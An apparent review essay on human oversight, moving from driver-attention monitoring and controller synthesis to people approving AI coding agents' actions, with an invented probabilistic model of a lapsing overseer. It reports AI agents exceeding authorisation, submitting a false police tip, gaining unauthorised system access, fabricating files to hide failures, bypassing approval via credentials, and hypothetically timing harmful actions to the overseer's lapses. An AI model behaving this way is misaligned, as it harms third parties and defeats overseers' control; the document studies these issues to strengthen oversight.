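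The experiment also gave the participants little chance to become tired or complacent. Each faced 45 takeover events in about an hour, including false alarms and hazards for which the car gave no warning. The accuracies therefore apply mainly to drivers occupied with another task. A driver who is drowsy after two uneventful hours may produce quite different sensor readings. Pakdamanian and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the network only on recorded simulator data and that real-world data could change the results.

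Accuracy alone also doesn't show how many alerts would be unnecessary. Suppose a driver is inattentive 10% of the time, and a classifier identifies each state correctly 90% of the time. In 1,000 readings, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 inattentive moments and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 attentive ones. Half of its 180 alerts would be unnecessary.

### Putting the classifier's mistakes into the model

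The 2021 controller model moves directly between levels of attention, as if the controller could see them. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, removed this assumption with a method called DeepDECS. It has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on test data for which the true state is known, and count each kind of mistake.
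2. Add the classifier's output to the Markov model alongside the true state, using the counts as probabilities. The controller can respond to the output but not to the true state.
3. Search for good controllers in this larger model.

DeepDECS can also count mistakes separately for predictions that pass certain checks and those that don't. One check is whether the network is at least 80% confident. Another is whether its answer would stay the same if the input changed slightly. Calinescu explains in *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* that the controller can then act confidently on trustworthy predictions and cautiously on the rest.

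The paper illustrates this with a robot that has to predict whether it is about to collide with another moving object. The table shows how often the robot's classifier was right in 49,000 test cases.

| Network's confidence | Right when on a collision course | Right when not on a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 93% | 95% |
| Below 80% | 89% | 50% |

When the path was clear and the network's confidence was low, its answers were no more accurate than chance. Only a quarter of its low-confidence collision warnings were correct, compared with about two thirds of its high-confidence ones. A controller that accounts for this difference can respond differently to the two kinds of warning.

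The model must also include how often the network is confident. For a robot on a collision course, the network is confident and right 41% of the time, confident and wrong 3%, unsure and right 50%, and unsure and wrong 6%. The paper's worked example leaves out this step, although its general formula includes it.

The driver system used DeepTake's data and three alerts: a light, a sound and a vibration. The goal was to find controllers that kept both risk and nuisance below fixed limits on a 45-minute trip. None of the controllers designed as if the classifier were always right was predicted to meet both limits, and their actual results differed from the predictions. DeepDECS found better controllers by including the classifier's mistakes in the model. The confidence check brought the biggest improvement, and adding the second check made little further difference. The search took five hours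 on five processors. In the car, both checks together would take about a tenth of a second per prediction.

DeepDECS can also show when better sensing won't help. If no controller with perfect sensing meets the requirements, no controller with a fallible classifier will either, so the designer needs better alerts or different limits. Calinescu and colleagues also prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. Even a check that is always wrong is useful, because the controller can act on the opposite of its result.

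That proof assumes the error probabilities are correct, but each extra check divides the test data into smaller groups. The driver system used a quarter of DeepTake's data for testing. If that means a quarter of the 765 takeover events, the test set has about 190. With three true levels, three predicted levels and four combinations of check results, there are 36 probabilities to estimate, from about five events each. With so little data, an extra check could make the controller worse in practice.

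The model also treats the classifier's repeated mistakes about a driver in the same state as independent, which causes the same problem as it does for repeated alerts. If a pair of sunglasses makes the classifier misread a driver every time, checking again doesn't help.

Newer methods could address part of this problem. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates a classifier's errors separately for each environment, which for a driver monitor could mean day and night. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS so that a robot can generate a new controller while operating, using error rates from an updated network. Doing this for drivers would require fresh data on their actual attentiveness, which is harder to get than data on whether a robot hit something.

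### Stopping when the driver doesn't respond

Calinescu and colleagues argue that DeepTake is accurate enough because the car doesn't depend on it for safety. If the driver ignores a takeover request, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping. Wrongly classing a driver as attentive may therefore cause an unnecessary stop, and wrongly classing one as inattentive may cause an unnecessary alert.

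Suppose a driver would be inattentive at 100 of 1,000 takeover requests, and the controller restores attention in time for 90 of those 100. The car then has to stop 10 times instead of 100. In a car that can stop safely, the controller's main benefit is fewer stops.

This argument fails if the car doesn't detect that it needs help. The UN rule behind the project's example requires an automated lane-keeping system to detect every situation that calls for a takeover request. The Uber car in Tempe detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, so a rule for unanswered requests would not have saved the pedestrian. Errors in reading the driver's attention are therefore more dangerous at Level 2, where the driver has to notice what the car has missed. The project left Level 2 for future work.

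Stopping has its own risks, because the car may come to rest in a motorway lane. The 2020 version of the UN rule limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. Braking at a steady 2 m/s², a car stops from 60 km/h in about 8 seconds and 69 metres. From 130 km/h, it needs about 18 seconds and 326 metres, and the traffic behind is also likely to be faster. Calinescu and colleagues assign a risk to stopping when they define the problem, but the states they list for their model don't include stopping, so it is unclear how the trade-offs on their Pareto front account for that risk.

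### Rules on driver monitoring

The UN lane-keeping rule requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and attentive. It suggests blinking, eye closure and deliberate movements of the head or body as evidence, but lets manufacturers choose their own method. The system has 30 seconds to establish that a driver has become unavailable. This is a long time for a Level 2 driver to be inattentive, but a car that can drive and stop by itself can tolerate the delay.

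A separate UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, in force since September 2024, covers cars whose drivers must keep supervising. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to strengthen its warnings if not. The European Union also requires monitoring in cars without such automation. Its rules require drowsiness warnings in all new cars from July 2024 and distraction warnings from July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the distraction system must warn a driver who has looked away from the road for 3.5 seconds, for example down at a phone.

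In the Tempe crash, the safety driver looked down six seconds before impact, so a warning under the EU distraction rule would have come with 2.5 seconds left. That is slightly less than the average takeover time in the simulator studies, although a quick driver might have braked or swerved in time. The warning would have been more useful during her 26.5-second glance on the first lap.

Most of her glances were probably too short to trigger it. If her 23 glances in the last three minutes took up about a third of that time, as her glances did over the whole drive, they averaged less than three seconds each. A monitor that added up the time spent looking away would detect this pattern, which a rule about single glances would miss.

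Umpaipant (2024) used a simulator to test alerts that adapted to the driver's mental state, including while drivers were typing. The alerts significantly improved response times and takeover performance. This supports adapting alerts to the driver, as Safe-SCAD's controller does, but a faster response to an alert doesn't mean the driver pays more attention between alerts. The UK government commissioned NatCen's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* in 2024 to review the evidence before regulating driver-controlled assistance.

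The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* lists a proof-of-concept system and new methods of analysis and synthesis as the project's main results, but no measured gain in drivers' attention. An experiment could compare the Safe-SCAD controller with a fixed schedule of alerts on long, uneventful drives and record how long drivers take to lose attention and recover it. The recordings would also supply the rates that the model needs.

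## How well do people oversee AI agents in practice?

People who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time seem to miss most of the dangerous ones. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests, and only 13.6% refused it. Testers did worse after many requests, but even early in a session they caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains a small part of the problem. In everyday use, people approve 97% of requests, which could mean that the agent behaves well or that few people read what they approve. There is much less evidence about people who watch several agents at once or review the work afterwards.

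### What the overseer sees

The overseer of a coding agent may do four different jobs, sometimes on the same project.

| Job | What the overseer sees | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | One command or file change | No limit, because the agent waits |
| Approving a plan | A description of the intended steps | No limit, because the agent waits |
| Watching | A running record of the agent's work | Until the action takes effect |
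| Reviewing afterwards | Changed files, test results, screenshots, logs | No limit, but the action has already happened |

An approval request has no deadline, but the work stops until the overseer answers, so reading it carefully delays the overseer's own project. The request may also leave out a fact the overseer needs to judge it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example based on the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A request to approve that deletion would look like what the user had asked for, so to catch a mistake the user would have to check that the name belonged to the right job.

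A plan is easier to read than a hundred commands, but the agent may not follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. These developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

People who watch an agent work have less time to step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Some people also switch between several agents running at once, as a user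 guide by gjiang-economics recommends. Someone who watches five agents in turn for a minute each leaves each one unwatched for four minutes, long enough for most stretches of work to end.

Reviewers often check evidence produced by the agent rather than the work itself. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, lists passing tests, screenshots and steps for reproducing a bug. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop a single harmful output, from oversight over days or weeks, which can only prevent future harm. They also distinguish handover from error detection, where the person must recognise that something is wrong. Most of the driver models concern handover, but all four jobs in the table depend on error detection.

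The first of these jobs is becoming less common. Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, a classifier (another AI model) reviews the riskier actions and blocks any it considers dangerous. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Overseers therefore see fewer routine requests, and the requests they do see are more likely to be difficult.

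### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the chance that the overseer refuses a harmful one, and *f* the chance that the overseer refuses a harmless one, perhaps because they would prefer another approach. Then

$$\text{refusal rate} = h\,d + (1-h)\,f$$

If the approval rate is 97%, the left side of the equation is 0.03, but the right side still has three unknowns. The table gives four invented cases, each with 30 refusals in 1,000 requests.

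| Overseer and agent | Harmful requests | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful overseer, unreliable agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive overseer, unreliable agent | 30 | 4 | 26 | 26 |
| Careful overseer, reliable agent | 1 | 1 | 29 | 0 |
| Inattentive overseer, reliable agent | 1 | 0 | 30 | 1 |

A careful overseer should approve nearly everything a good agent does. In Anthropic's sample of actions by agents its customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a high approval rate is not alarming in itself.

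Anthropic nevertheless suspects that many users approve requests by reflex, and points out that they reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. This comparison is suggestive, but users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design or having described the task badly. They have much less reason to disagree with a command that lists the files in a folder.

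In an earlier post, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93%, so refusals fell from 7% to 3% within months. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have improved, or the mix of users and requests may have changed.

The rate also leaves out actions the agent took without a permission request. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users who dislike interruptions can therefore be missing from the approval data entirely, even though their agents' actions still need oversight.

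### One dangerous command per tester

Measuring *d* directly requires knowing which requests are harmful. To arrange this, Anthropic ran a test with professional testers hired for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text was different.

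Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. It is less certain whether the result applies to people doing their own work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer with a production database. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were more obvious than the deletion of a job with the wrong name. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

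Testers caught about 17% of planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

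Approval fatigue also may not be the same as driver fatigue. After 50 harmless requests, a person may be tired, or may have learned to expect another harmless one. The safety driver in the Tempe crash was well rested but used to uneventful trips. A break should help a tired overseer, but it won't do much for someone who has correctly learned that almost every request is safe. The experiment counts requests instead of hours, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused ordinary commands, so it is unclear, as in the older vigilance studies, whether they became worse at recognising danger or more reluctant to refuse.

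Neither explanation accounts for why testers caught so few dangerous commands even early in their sessions. If every tester had performed as well as those early in their sessions, the overall catch rate would have risen from 13.6% to about 17%, and more than four in five dangerous commands would still have gone through. A model of an overseer who starts out reliable and then tires, like the model of the drone operator, would greatly overestimate how well these testers did at the start.

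### Where people and the classifier both fail

The classifier blocked 89% of the same planted commands. We can work out from Anthropic's totals how often the testers and the classifier both failed on the same command.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company could keep both checks by having a person review whatever the classifier allowed. If the testers' errors were independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of its 116 misses, or about 16, but they caught six. Commands that the classifier misses seem to be harder for people to catch as well, so multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how often both checks fail. In practice the person might do even worse, because people who know that a classifier has already checked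 a command have less reason to read it.

An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. In these actions, Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

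In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant. The planted-command experiment could not measure this advantage because its commands were unrelated to what the testers wanted. A fairer test of people would use actions that are dangerous only because of what the user intended.

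Data from real use also favour the classifier, though less decisively. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

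### Experienced users approve fewer actions and interrupt more

In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. People also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of its turns (stretches of work between stops) to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as users changing from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Under manual approval, a user has little need to interrupt, because the agent already stops for approval. The rise in interruptions counts against the idea that experienced users stop looking. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

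Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than stopping a harmful action. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to take over the next step. Anthropic's usage reports don't include the number of harmful actions that occurred while users were watching, which we would need to estimate how many they miss. The reports also leave out how long people spend on each review, which would help show whether they read an action before approving it.

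Fewer interventions can be a good sign, because a better agent needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But a better agent also gives its overseer less practice at noticing faults, so overseers could have become worse at detecting them over the same period.

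### A false police tip, found months later

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages as an exercise for Anthropic. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

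The journalist Ava Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases under sensitive forms that Claude submitted when it should not have, and describes the impact of all the cases it covers as minimal. The limited impact was partly luck, since a more convincing tip might have got past the spam filter, and detectives would have had almost 12 weeks to act on it.

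The published accounts don't suggest that anyone was watching the form or had to approve it. If no one was, this was a gap in coverage rather than a lapse of attention, and a model of a tiring overseer would not have accounted for it. Requiring approval before every form submission would have created a chance to stop the tip, though perhaps a small one, given how the paid testers performed. According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic instead cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This measure doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

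Such cases are hard to find afterwards because there are so many records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. That incident happened in January 2026 and was not discovered until August.

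Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one per minute would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding all four is statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as about 50%. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

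### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor oversight is a consequence of how companies build and use agents, and that it gets worse with use. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can assess them, while that person is also trying to get their own work done.
2. Repeated requests encourage quick, automatic approval instead of slow analysis.
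3. As the agent does more, the person loses track of the task and, over time, some of the skill needed to judge it.
4. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that a tired person will accept. This would weaken oversight further.

The first two steps have the best support in evidence about AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of approval fatigue, the research on developers' shortcuts, and accounts from programmers, one of whom calls the work "stultifying". In its planted-command experiment, Anthropic measured a decline within a single session.

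The third step relies more on older research. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it needs help. Later studies found that operators who only monitor a system lose awareness of what it is doing. Mitchell and colleagues add newer evidence on generative AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent, and they describe no study that tracked what overseers of agents caught over a period of months. Their slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", is a reasonable long-term prediction, but the direct evidence covers only short periods.

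The fourth step is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and support it by analogy with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users, who then prefer the chatbots that flatter them. They also cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating files. They do not test whether developers' use of approval data has made any agent harder to oversee.

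One of the three objections they consider is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second point is weaker than the first, because the rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users might be a sign of adaptation. Testing this would require planting errors and comparing how well users with different levels of experience catch them.

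Mitchell and colleagues think better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, would solve only part of the problem. Their proposals include grouping related actions for review and requiring explicit verification before consequential ones. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, and that a person who has stopped reading commands may not read explanations either. They also want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff and reward careful review, because tools can't shorten a working day or ensure that the reviewer understands the subject. Breaks would address only the decline within a session, which in Anthropic's experiment was the smaller part of the problem.

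Mitchell and colleagues also answer the remaining objection, that well-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. They say that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on users' preferences can't be relied on to produce them if users prefer fluent, agreeable answers. Anthropic's results suggest a more immediate challenge, that an automated check may do the routine part of oversight better than a person. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks as a supplement to human review. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If automated checks handled the routine work, those people would face rare, difficult decisions with little recent practice, the conditions Bainbridge warned about.

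## What would the same pipeline look like for an AI agent's overseer?

The driving models can be adapted to a person who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time. Nobody appears to have published a formal verification of such an overseer, so the model below is a proposal and its numbers are invented. In the main example, an overseer who drifts in and out of attention faces two harmful actions in a session and misses 0.57 of them on average. Regular breaks help, though an overseer who never drifts but can't recognise half of the harmful actions does worse than one who drifts. Formal methods can already check whether an agent asks a person before doing something risky, but not yet how good the person's answer is likely to be.

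### Four parts and their driving counterparts

Shaikh and Krishnan divided their model into the vehicle, the driver and the environment. An overseer model also needs a separate part for the interface, because the choice of what to ask affects both the agent and the person.

| Part | In a driving model | In an overseer model |
|---|---|---|
| System | The car and its automation | The agent and the actions it proposes |
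| Behaviour model | The driver's fatigue, attention and reaction time | The overseer's attention and chance of catching a harmful action |
| Interface | Takeover requests and alerts | The rules that decide which actions need approval, and what each request shows |
| Environment | Road and traffic | Files, accounts and services, where some actions can be undone |

The simplest model of the agent gives each action a fixed probability of being harmful and leaves out what happens after a refusal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents, including one in which a safeguard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents in that study completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they found other unsafe routes. A more realistic model therefore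 lets the agent try again, which gives the overseer another chance to make a mistake.

The behaviour model needs at least two states, attentive and disengaged, and the overseer has a different chance of catching a harmful action in each. Reaction time matters much less than it does in a car, because the agent waits for an answer. The overseer can also recover without a break, unlike the modelled drone operator, who stayed tired after a certain number of tasks.

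The interface lets some actions through and sends the rest to the overseer. Its rules only work if the agent can't bypass them. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that holds the credential for merging code into a project, and so can merge directly and skip the approval step. The paper proposes giving the credential only to a component that checks for a recorded approval. The record should also include the evidence the overseer reviewed, so that an approval of one version can't authorise another.

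The environment determines how much a miss matters. A deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, but a payment or a published password may be impossible to undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a combination of a model, the software around it, its environment and whoever delegates authority to it. On this view, the same AI model can be safe in a test folder and dangerous with access to a bank account, so a verification result applies only to the combination that was modelled.

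The combined model repeats these steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, which may be harmful.
2. The interface lets the action through or sends an approval request.
3. The overseer approves or refuses, with a probability that depends on attention.
4. If the action goes ahead, the environment changes, either reversibly or irreversibly.
5. The overseer's attention may change before the next request.

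### Properties to check

The most basic property is that no irreversible action takes effect without approval. In temporal logic this is

$$\mathbf{AG}\,\neg(\textit{executed} \wedge \textit{irreversible} \wedge \neg\textit{approved})$$

Here **A** means "on every path", **G** means "at every point", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The property contains no probabilities, and checking it requires no data about people. An overseer who approves everything without reading it also satisfies the property.

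The next property limits how often that happens. If each step of the model is one request, the following formula requires the chance of at least one miss in 200 requests to be below 10%:

`P<0.1 [ F<=200 "miss" ]`

The expected number of misses is more useful for comparing designs:

`R{"misses"}=? [ C<=200 ]`

A designer could also limit the overseer's workload, for example by requiring that nobody answer more than 25 requests without a break. Such a limit can give an early warning because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, agents can overwhelm their reviewers long before any particular failure gets through.

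The last two formulas depend on what counts as a miss, and people may disagree about that. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a language model played three reviewers who judged 125 actions by coding agents. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. The reviewers' agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The organisation using the agent has to decide which actions it wants stopped before anyone computes a miss rate.

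### Two hundred approval requests

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an overseer answers 200 approval requests in a session and each has a 1% chance of being harmful, so we expect two harmful requests. The overseer starts attentive. Between one request and the next, an attentive overseer becomes disengaged with probability 0.02, and a disengaged one becomes attentive again with probability 0.05. An attentive overseer catches 90% of harmful requests and a disengaged one catches 20%.

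Let *d*<sub>n</sub> be the chance that the overseer is disengaged at request *n*. Someone is disengaged at the next request either by staying disengaged, with probability 0.95, or by drifting off, with probability 0.02:

$$d_{n+1} = 0.95\,d_n + 0.02\,(1 - d_n) = 0.02 + 0.93\,d_n$$

Since the overseer starts attentive, *d*<sub>1</sub> is 0, and the solution is

$$d_n = \tfrac{2}{7}\left(1 - 0.93^{\,n-1}\right)$$

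| Request | Chance of being disengaged | Chance of missing a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 14% | 20% |
| 25 | 24% | 26% |
| 50 | 28% | 29% |
| 200 | 29% | 30% |

Most of the decline happens within the first 25 requests. After that, recoveries almost balance new lapses, and the overseer is disengaged about two sevenths of the time.

Adding up *d*<sub>n</sub> over all the requests gives the expected number answered while disengaged:

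$$\tfrac{2}{7}\left(200 - \frac{1 - 0.93^{200}}{0.07}\right) \approx 53$$

The overseer therefore answers about 147 requests attentively and 53 while disengaged. The expected number of misses is

$$0.01 \times (147 \times 0.1 + 53 \times 0.8) \approx 0.57$$

In this model, the overseer has a 42% chance of at least one miss in a session, far above the 10% limit. If misses at different requests were independent, the chance would be about 1 − e<sup>−0.57</sup>, or 44%. The model's figure is slightly lower because a lapse lasts 20 requests on average, so misses tend to fall in the same sessions and leave more sessions with none. Even an overseer who stayed attentive throughout would have an 18% chance of at least one miss.

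Retries make the result worse. Suppose the agent retries each refused harmful action once, in a different form, and the overseer's attention doesn't change between attempts. An attentive overseer then lets the harm through with probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, and a disengaged one with probability 0.96. Expected misses rise from 0.57 to 0.79.

### Comparing designs by expected misses

The next table compares several ways of arranging the work. In each case, two harmful actions are expected per session.

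| Design | Expected misses | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 requests without a break | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 200 requests, with a break after every 25 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 50 requests without a break | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 200 requests, always attentive, catches 90% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 200 requests, always attentive, catches 50% | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The second row assumes that a break fully restores attention, in which case seven breaks prevent a total of 0.16 expected misses. A single break halfway through would prevent only 0.03, because the overseer's attention drifts back to its usual level within a few dozen requests. Breaks have to be frequent to make much difference, and even a break after every ten requests would leave 0.31 expected misses.

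In the third row, a filter approves 150 harmless actions automatically, so the overseer has less time to drift. The result assumes the filter never approves a harmful action. If it approves more than about 5% of harmful actions, the design does worse than sending all 200 requests to the overseer. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the commands planted among its testers' requests. A filter with that miss rate would raise the expected number of misses to 0.65.

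Combining the two measures does not reduce expected misses further. Fifty requests with one break in the middle also give 0.41, because this design and the one with seven breaks both have unbroken runs of 25 requests, and the overseer is disengaged for the same share of each run. The combination is still attractive because it needs only one break.

The last row shows that competence can matter more than alertness. The overseer who drifts catches 71% of harmful actions on average, far more than one who reads every request carefully but can recognise only half of the harmful ones. Training, or requests that explain the action better, may therefore help more than a rest schedule.

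Anthropic's experiment suggests that real overseers may be in this position. Its testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. If we crudely treat these as the catch rates of attentive and disengaged overseers, the model gives 1.72 misses out of two. Keeping the overseer attentive throughout would reduce this only to 1.66.

### Worst-case timing

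A spreadsheet could do all of this arithmetic. A model checker becomes useful when the model contains choices that nobody can assign probabilities to, such as the order of the agent's actions.

Suppose exactly two of the 200 actions are harmful and the model leaves their timing open. If the agent fixes the timing before the session starts, the worst choice is the last two requests. The overseer has a 30% chance of missing each one, so the expected number of misses is 0.60, hardly more than before.

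Expected misses rise to 1.57 if the agent can time its two actions according to the overseer's attention. The overseer lapses at least once in 98% of sessions, so an agent that waited for a lapse could almost always submit both actions to a disengaged person. This worst case was too pessimistic for roadworks, but it may be more realistic for an agent, which could infer the overseer's attention from how quickly they answer. Hiding response times from the agent would make the lower figure more appropriate.

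An attacker who can't observe the overseer might instead send many harmless requests first. This achieves little in the two-state model, because the chance of a miss never exceeds 30%, however long the session. But that result depends on the assumption that the overseer recovers at the same rate under any workload.

### Bounds on uncertain numbers

A checker can also work with a range for each probability. Suppose we know the drift and return rates only to within a factor of two, so the drift rate is between 0.01 and 0.04 and the return rate is between 0.025 and 0.1. The catch rates stay the same.

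| Design | Lowest expected misses | Highest expected misses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 requests without a break | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 50 requests without a break | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 200 requests, with a break after every 25 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The ranges overlap, but the ranking holds for any drift and return rates in these ranges, because a longer unbroken run leaves the overseer disengaged for a larger share of the requests. A designer could therefore choose among the three options without measuring either rate precisely. It would be more important to check that breaks restore attention and that the filter rarely approves anything harmful.

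Tests of real overseers could supply the ranges for the catch rates. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, use a similar approach for fallible software tools, such as a detector of personal data. They test the tool on cases with known answers, count its failures and take the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard, cautious confidence interval for proportions. If a person missed 2 of 20 planted actions, this method would give an upper limit of 28% for their miss rate at 95% confidence, although the observed rate is 10%.

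Their method also doesn't require errors to be independent. This is useful when a person and a classifier check the same actions, because their errors tended to coincide in Anthropic's experiment. Without an assumption about how the errors are related, the share of commands that both miss can be at most the smaller of their two miss rates, which was the classifier's 11%. The observed share was 10.4%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues do assume that an attacker can't influence how often a tool fails, which would be hard to defend for a person, because a persuasive or badly timed request can mislead them.

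### Finding a schedule

Model checkers can search for a schedule of requests and breaks, much as the Safe-SCAD project searched for a schedule of alerts. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that this kind of synthesis produces either a strategy that meets the requirements or evidence that none exists. In our example, no schedule of breaks could bring expected misses below 0.15, because even a permanently attentive overseer misses 0.20. The designer would have to improve the overseer's catch rate, send the overseer fewer harmful actions or relax the requirement.

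If the overseer's breaks must be fixed in advance and every request is equally likely to be harmful, equal spacing is best. If the danger is concentrated in one part of the session, the schedule should change. For example, when an agent spends most of a session reading files and then releases software to customers at the end, a break just before the release is more useful than one in the middle of the reading.

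A schedule that responds to the overseer could do much better. If a perfect sensor detected each lapse before the next request and the interface then called a break, the overseer would answer every request attentively and miss only 0.20 harmful actions, with about four breaks per session. With fixed breaks, the overseer misses twice as many and is interrupted seven times. Real sensors make mistakes, so the model would have to include their error rates, as Safe-SCAD's later work did for drivers. If the interface can observe only clues such as response times, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the controller must act without knowing the exact state. These models are generally much harder to solve.

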